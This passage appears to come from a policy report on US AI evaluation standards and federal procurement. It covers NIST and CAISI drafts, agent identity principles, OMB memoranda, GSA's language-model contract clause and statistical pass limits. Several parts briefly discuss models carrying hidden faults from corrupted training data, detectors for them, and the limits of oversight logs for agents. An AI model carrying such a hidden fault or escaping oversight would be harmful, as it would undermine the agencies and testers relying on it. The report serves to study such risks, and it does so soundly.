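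| AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Ten principles for agent identity in October 2026; a practice guide is to follow |
| NIST AI Consortium | November 2023 | Renamed in May 2026; members commented on the October incident practices |
| International measurement network | November 2024 | Best-practice document in July 2026 |

NIST produces the AI 800 series on its own, so the documents can appear quickly, but some remain drafts for a long time. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments on the second version of AI 800-1 until 15 March 2025, and NIST's list of CAISI releases still showed no final version in May 2026. The numbering has changed. The draft on uplift is SP 2400-801, and NIST (2026) reissued its taxonomy of attacks in November as draft SP 2400-102.

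AI 800-3 shows what such a document can settle. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions ten times each, and 80% of the answers are correct. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of independent answers. With *n* = 1,000 the margin is about 2.5 percentage points. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add nothing. The tester then has only 100 independent answers, and the margin is about 8 points, as in the earlier example of a model tested once on 100 questions. NIST recommends a kind of statistical model, the generalised linear mixed model, that can separate differences between questions from variation between repeated answers. It tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three public tests.

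NIST's "zero drafts" pilot aims to give a standards committee a nearly complete text that has been through at least two rounds of public comment. A committee normally starts with a short proposal and writes the text itself. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) reported the start of the pilot in March 2025. NIST picked two of four possible subjects and dropped the other two for now: methods for dealing with synthetic content and a map of AI concepts.

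*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft from NIST's pilot, took 16 months and covers what developers should publish about their models and datasets. NIST still has to revise the draft and submit it to a standards body (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026), where it expects the text to change again. Sixteen months is almost as long as ISO's shortest schedule for a whole standard, so the pilot will save time only if the committee then moves much faster than usual. The pilot may still be worthwhile if it achieves NIST's other aim of bringing in people who would never join a committee.

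CAISI started the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NSF is a partner, so results from university research have at least one formal route into this work.

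The identity project has gone furthest. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October its staff published ten design principles on a NIST blog, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. The project will demonstrate the principles in practice and share its findings with standards bodies.

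NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. It has six task groups, including one on the testing zero draft, one on documentation templates, and one that resumes earlier work on chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from late July, the consortium's activity started in January 2024 and was expected to resume "in earnest" in August. By October, consortium members were commenting on the incident response practices through a group on agent monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

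Only organisations can join the consortium, and each must name everyone who takes part. They also sign a research agreement that allows them to make only a short approved statement about the consortium in public. A member that wants to publish an opinion article must send NIST the text for clearance. These rules prevent companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but also make it harder for members to criticise the consortium's work in public.

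The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It began as a network of AI safety institutes. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions about automated tests. NIST describes the consensus as preliminary in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

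The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July with a longer document for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. It leaves open whether testers with little money may run a cheaper version of an evaluation and still call it good practice. Ten governments' testing bodies can agree on a text much faster than SC 42 can, but the result is guidance rather than a consensus standard.

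### How far one practice has gone

Both NIST's draft and the network's document include capability elicitation, the practice of getting a model's best performance before recording a score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with a plain prompt, and 65 after the tester clarifies the instructions and reduces needless refusals. The second figure better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve. But a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt to the same 100 tasks will eventually overstate the model's ability. The network therefore advises testers to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

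The practice has no single founding paper. CAISI drew AI 800-2 from its own evaluations with American developers and from wider research, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The dates below are for the guidance on automated tests as a whole.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Network members, companies and other experts compare practices in San Diego | – |
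| 30 January 2026 | NIST publishes AI 800-2 as a draft | About two months |
| 13 February 2026 | The network publishes its list | Two weeks |
| 31 March 2026 | Comments on the draft close | Six and a half weeks |
| July 2026 | The network publishes its best-practice document | Three to four months |
| Mid-November 2026 | No final AI 800-2 in NIST's list of AI news | About four months |

After eleven months, elicitation had reached the third of the seven steps. The two documents use different names for it, and NIST's is "performance optimisation". The zero draft on testing is unlikely to take it further, because NIST has decided to leave out specific methods. If an ISO committee took up elicitation in January 2027 and kept to the normal schedule, a standard would appear between mid-2028 and the beginning of 2030.

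Developers replace models much faster. GPT-5 was about eight months old when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the much stronger GPT-5.5. By mid-November, AI 800-2 had been a draft for longer than those eight months. A standard on elicitation would have to work for models several generations newer than those CAISI tested when it wrote the draft.

### Do standards freeze immature science?

A standard records what its committee knew at the time, and changing it takes another round of drafts and votes. ISO requires a review only every five years. A committee writing a standard in 2022 for detecting hidden faults would probably have chosen methods that TrojAI's evaluators now consider obsolete for large language models. A standard that set a pass mark of 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, would be nearly useless today, because all three models in CAISI's comparison scored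 90% or more.

The standards community is also still catching up with older technology. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, told GovCIO Media in 2026 that the community had barely worked out how to measure predictive systems. Most organisations still use those systems, while developers have moved on to agents.

Supporters of early standards can reply that a process standard specifies how to test, but not which test to use or what score is acceptable. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. It also asks them to check that the test is still hard enough to distinguish between good models, and to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample of answers. These steps do not depend on a particular model or benchmark. The network's document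 does not cover how to interpret results, so its members did not have to agree on what score is safe.

The reply is convincing for statistics, record-keeping and the design of tests. A rule about margins of error, for example, will probably still be correct in five years. NIST also ranks testing methods ahead of test datasets, which supports the reply.

It's much less convincing for the dangers that worry safety researchers most. The network's document excludes red teaming, uplift studies and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and it leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other guidance. It also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score. If buyers asked for compliance with a standard on automated tests, developers might run more of those tests and fewer of the difficult ones.

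A developer could also follow every step of a process standard while testing something harmless. For example, it could carefully evaluate its coding model's grasp of chemistry and report the margin of error correctly, but never look for hidden faults. A standard can reduce this danger by requiring developers to report what the test did not cover, but somebody still has to decide which tests a coding model needs.

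### Company influence

Companies have a lot of influence over AI standards, partly by design. NIST supports an "industry-led, market-driven" approach, and developers employ many of the people who have tested frontier models. A committee without those people could easily write requirements that nobody can carry out.

A developer also gains if the standard describes what it already does, because its rivals then have to change to meet it. It doesn't need a majority to influence the standard, because a consensus body has to try to resolve objections. A company that keeps objecting to a demanding test can delay it until the others accept a weaker one. Companies have less of this power in SC 42, where countries vote, but a multinational company can have employees in several national delegations.

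Committee work also takes years of staff time, which a patients' group or a small hospital can rarely spare. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told GovCIO Media that discussions often became so technical that other professionals couldn't see where their work fitted in. According to MeriTalk, the AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of 22 October 2026, would have NIST write voluntary standards with a roundtable that includes AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The results would be consensus standards under Circular A-119 only if the roundtable's membership were open and balanced.

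Commenting on NIST's drafts is a much cheaper way to take part. Civil rights and civil society groups did this for AI 800-2. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the draft and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. But NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, so outsiders can't easily tell whose suggestions it accepted. NIST does put comments on zero drafts on the public record, and its cryptographers also publish an answer to every comment, a rule they adopted after the Dual_EC affair. CAISI could do the same for the AI 800 series without new legal powers, though answering hundreds of comments would take up much of a small staff's time.

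## How can evaluation results enter federal purchasing?

An agency buying a coding model can cite NIST's test method in its order, and a seller who signs the contract then has to use that method. The obligation covers only that seller and that order, but the agency can create it without waiting for a standards committee or a new law.

### Where a requirement can enter

An agency can use test results at six points in a purchase. The table shows how it could address the hidden fault at each point. These are possibilities, not current rules.

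| Point of entry | Who controls it | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Agencies ask every seller for the result of a hidden-fault test |
| Acquisition clause | GSA or another purchasing authority | The government may run the detector on any model it buys |
| Security authorisation | The federal cloud security programme and the agency | A service gets no government data until its model passes |
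| Solicitation, the invitation to bid | The buying agency | Bidders with better results score higher |
| Acceptance test | The buying agency | The agency pays only if the model passes |
| Monitoring after purchase | The agency and the seller | The seller repeats the test after every update |

A memorandum applies to almost every agency, and its drafters can't foresee each purchase, so they have to use general terms, whereas a solicitation covers one purchase and can name the test, the sample and the pass mark. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into workable procedures. A NIST test method would be such a tool, because it would let a contracting officer ask for something more exact than a "safe" model.

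Security authorisation is the best precedent. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that agencies use, building on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Companies that want to sell cloud services to the government therefore have to meet requirements that NIST wrote. However, FedRAMP only examines how a service protects data, so it doesn't cover a model's behaviour.

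### What the White House memoranda require

In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda intended mainly to speed up AI adoption, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the slow pace of adoption. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, M-25-21 directs agencies to remove barriers to innovation and get more from their existing investments.

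M-25-21 also contains the main safety duty, which falls on the agency, not the seller. Before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, which strongly affects people's rights or safety, it must test the system and assess its likely effects, and it must then keep monitoring the system. The agency chooses the test. M-25-22 covers the contract, including protection against dependence on one supplier. Under the same memo, agencies should also consider requiring new disclosures when a seller adds AI features.

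The third memorandum, M-26-04, is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, OMB's director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a large language model. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards a political doctrine. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

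Agencies must ask each seller for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing the model, user instructions, and a way for users to report bad answers. The card often includes known risks and benchmark scores, so evaluation results already reach agencies when they buy language models, though the scores usually come from the developer. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

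Vought allows an agency to consider these disclosures when comparing bids, not just when checking neutrality, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant criteria. An agency buying a coding model could announce that it will give credit for a good result on an independent test for hidden faults. Running the detector itself would be harder for the agency, because Vought advises agencies to avoid requiring sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. The detector requires access to the model's internals, so the developer would probably have to run it or let an outside tester run it on the developer's computers.

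The neutrality rules don't restrict NIST's own research. Vought excludes test methods that an agency develops for the public or for the government as a whole, and gives red teaming as an example.

The Pentagon turned the M-26-04 memo into contract language in October 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, October 23, 2026). A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output appears to break the memo's principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. If the contractor refuses to correct the problem, the department can treat the refusal as a violation of a material term, one important enough to affect payment or justify ending the contract. Pentagon buyers may adapt the wording to the purchase. They could use the same procedure for a model that fails a security test, but they would need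 to add that test to the contract because the guidance addresses accuracy and neutrality.

### GSA's clause of October 2026

GSA's clause covers much more than neutrality. The agency published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a temporary departure from GSA's purchasing regulation, although Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) calls it a final rule in the title. To make it permanent, GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking, including another round of public comments.

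The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own office work is normally exempt. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts from which other agencies order. It planned to add the clause there on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause can then apply to purchases by agencies that had no part in writing it.

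The table separates the GSA provisions by purpose and draws mainly on MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Purpose | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Safety and oversight | The government may run automated assessments and suspend the model at any time; people must be able to intervene; the contractor reports weaker safeguards within seven days |
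| Security | Government data normally stays on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services; the contractor reports security incidents within 72 hours |
| Data rights | The government owns its data; the contractor may not train models on it without permission |
| Accuracy and neutrality | The contractor makes "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; assessments may look for bias and unsolicited ideological content |
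| Foreign influence | The contractor favours American systems and discloses changes made for foreign governments |

GSA's right to run assessments matters most for safety research. GSA may test for "safety" and for "other factors determined by the Government", wording broad enough to cover a new CAISI test without a contract change. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which may help GSA's testers much as waivers help CAISI's. GSA can suspend a model that does badly, but FedScoop's account mentions no passing score, so a seller can't tell from the reported provisions what result would be good enough.

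The seven-day notice covers changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards, make its answers less truthful or more biased, or degrade its performance. A developer that deliberately loosened the model's refusals would have to report it, but the notice wouldn't reveal a hidden fault from corrupted training data that the developer hadn't noticed. Oversight is similarly limited because, when an AI agent works through several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An investigator could see that the agent wrote a piece of code without learning why the code contained a security hole.

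The clause also refers to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while doing work described in the framework's Appendix A, such as designing or operating a model. This gives the appendix legal force as a list of activities, but doesn't oblige anyone to follow the framework's advice on managing risk.

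### What CAISI supplies to USAi

Most agencies have no AI testing team. GSA's USAi platform lets agency staff try several companies' models in one secure place, and GSA promoted it as a way to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The platform was free at first, but GSA has since decided to charge for it, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A small agency that has to pay may skip the trial and rely on the seller's test scores.

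CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help with the evaluations. According to GSA, CAISI supplies software tools and advice on methods, and helps GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and test models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science in federal procurement through USAi* (2026) adds that they will produce tools for measuring performance after an agency starts using a model.

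The buying agency still decides which tasks matter, how many errors it can tolerate and whether a better score is worth a higher price. A benefits office might reject a model that invents legal rules even if the model is excellent at summarising meetings. Neither announcement gives CAISI a veto over a purchase.

The two announcements show that GSA and CAISI have set up a way for test results to inform federal purchasing, but they describe plans, and neither cites a purchase that depended on a result. The halt to CAISI's published assessments of named models needn't keep results from informing purchases, because CAISI could still give them to GSA privately.

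### What does a 5% failure limit mean?

Suppose an agency's contract allows a coding model to fail on 5% of tasks. The agency runs 500 tests, and the model fails 20, or 4%. The seller claims a pass, but the agency's statistician points out that another 500 tasks might have produced 30 failures, or 6%.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true failure rates. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tests and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

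(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 500, the interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The estimate is below the 5% limit, but the upper end of the interval is above it. If the contract says only "no more than 5%", both sides could claim to be right.

The model can pass with up to 25 failures if the limit applies to the estimated failure rate, but with no more than 15 if it applies to the upper end of the confidence interval. The next table shows how this choice determines who bears the risk of an unlucky sample.

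| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the estimate counts | Chance of passing if the upper end counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 4% | 89% | 15% |
| 6% | 20% | Less than 1% |

Under the first rule, the agency accepts one in five models that are worse than the contract allows. Under the second, it rejects most models that fail 4% of the time, even though they meet the limit. More tests would reduce both kinds of error. If the model kept failing 4% of the time, the upper end of its estimated failure rate would drop to 5% after about 1,825 tests. The agency might accept the cheaper test for software that drafts internal emails and pay for the longer one if a mistake could stop someone's benefits.

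The contract also has to limit retakes. Under the estimate rule, a model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the agency uses new tasks each time. The parties should agree on what counts as a failure, who chooses the tasks and which version of the model they are testing. The tasks should be a random sample of the agency's actual work, or the interval won't describe the model's failure rate on that work.

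Twenty security holes could do far more harm than 20 clumsy pieces of code, but both would produce the same failure rate, so the agency may want a separate limit for serious failures. These 500 tests would probably not reveal the hidden fault, so the agency would also need a separate requirement for the detector.

### How much can the government demand?

GSA can put one clause into many contracts, and a company that wants federal business has to accept it or negotiate. But developers also sell their models to businesses and the public around the world, so they can decline to sell to the government if a test costs more than the federal sales are worth. The agency may also be buying from a reseller that can't change the model or see its training records. Vought acknowledges that the information such a seller can provide depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

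The history of GSA's clause shows some of this pressure. The March draft banned AI components that non-American entities had made, developed or controlled. GSA dropped the ban in June after criticism from industry, and it received more than 75 comments before issuing the final version. That version applies to fewer products and sets a "best efforts" standard for checking subcontractors. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), FedScoop's follow-up article, reported that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The changes don't prove that GSA gave in on safety, because a ban on every foreign component could have excluded useful open-source software, and GSA kept its right to test models. It also strengthened its right to suspend them, which in the June draft had lasted only until the seller fixed the problem.

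The government's small market share matters less when agencies ask for evidence that a developer can reuse with other customers. A developer that pays once for an independent hidden-fault test can show the report to a federal agency, a bank and a hospital. It has much less reason to rebuild its model for one agency, or to make improvements that go only into a government version.

Weak testing skills are a problem whatever the government's market share. A contracting officer may know how to compare prices but not how to tell whether 500 tests are enough, or whether a developer chose a flattering benchmark. The officer could copy a NIST method into a contract without noticing that it measures the wrong thing. CAISI's checklists should help officers avoid common mistakes, but the agency still needs people who know the work and can recognise a bad answer. An outside tester is another option,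 provided that the agency rather than the seller chooses it.

Depending on one supplier can make it hard for an agency to act on an evaluation, even when the evaluation clearly shows a failure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, GAO chief scientist Sterling Thomas said agencies have relied heavily on free trials and discounts from AI companies. He expected federal use to slow over the following eight to ten months as the discounts ended. An agency that has trained its staff on one model and connected it to its records may pay the higher price to avoid repeating that work with another. At the same event, Justin Herman of Cognition, an AI company, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to results. His company could gain from such contracts, but they would also give agencies a reason to measure performance, since payment would depend on it.

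GSA's clause only partly protects agencies from the cost of ending a contract. If the government ends a contract because the seller broke it, the seller's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the seller would owe at most $1 million. If decommissioning cost $1.5 million, the agency would cover the remaining $500,000.

The government can drop a supplier quickly, as President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology showed. But that order was unrelated to any failed test. If developers think politics matters more than test scores, they have less reason to pay for good evaluations.

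An agency can act on a bad evaluation result more easily if it has several suppliers. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks. GovWin says this approach prevents lock-in, but it will do so only if staff can switch between suppliers. If an agency suspends a faulty coding model, it needs a second model that has already passed the same tests and works with the agency's software. Otherwise, its programmers will press to get the first one back.
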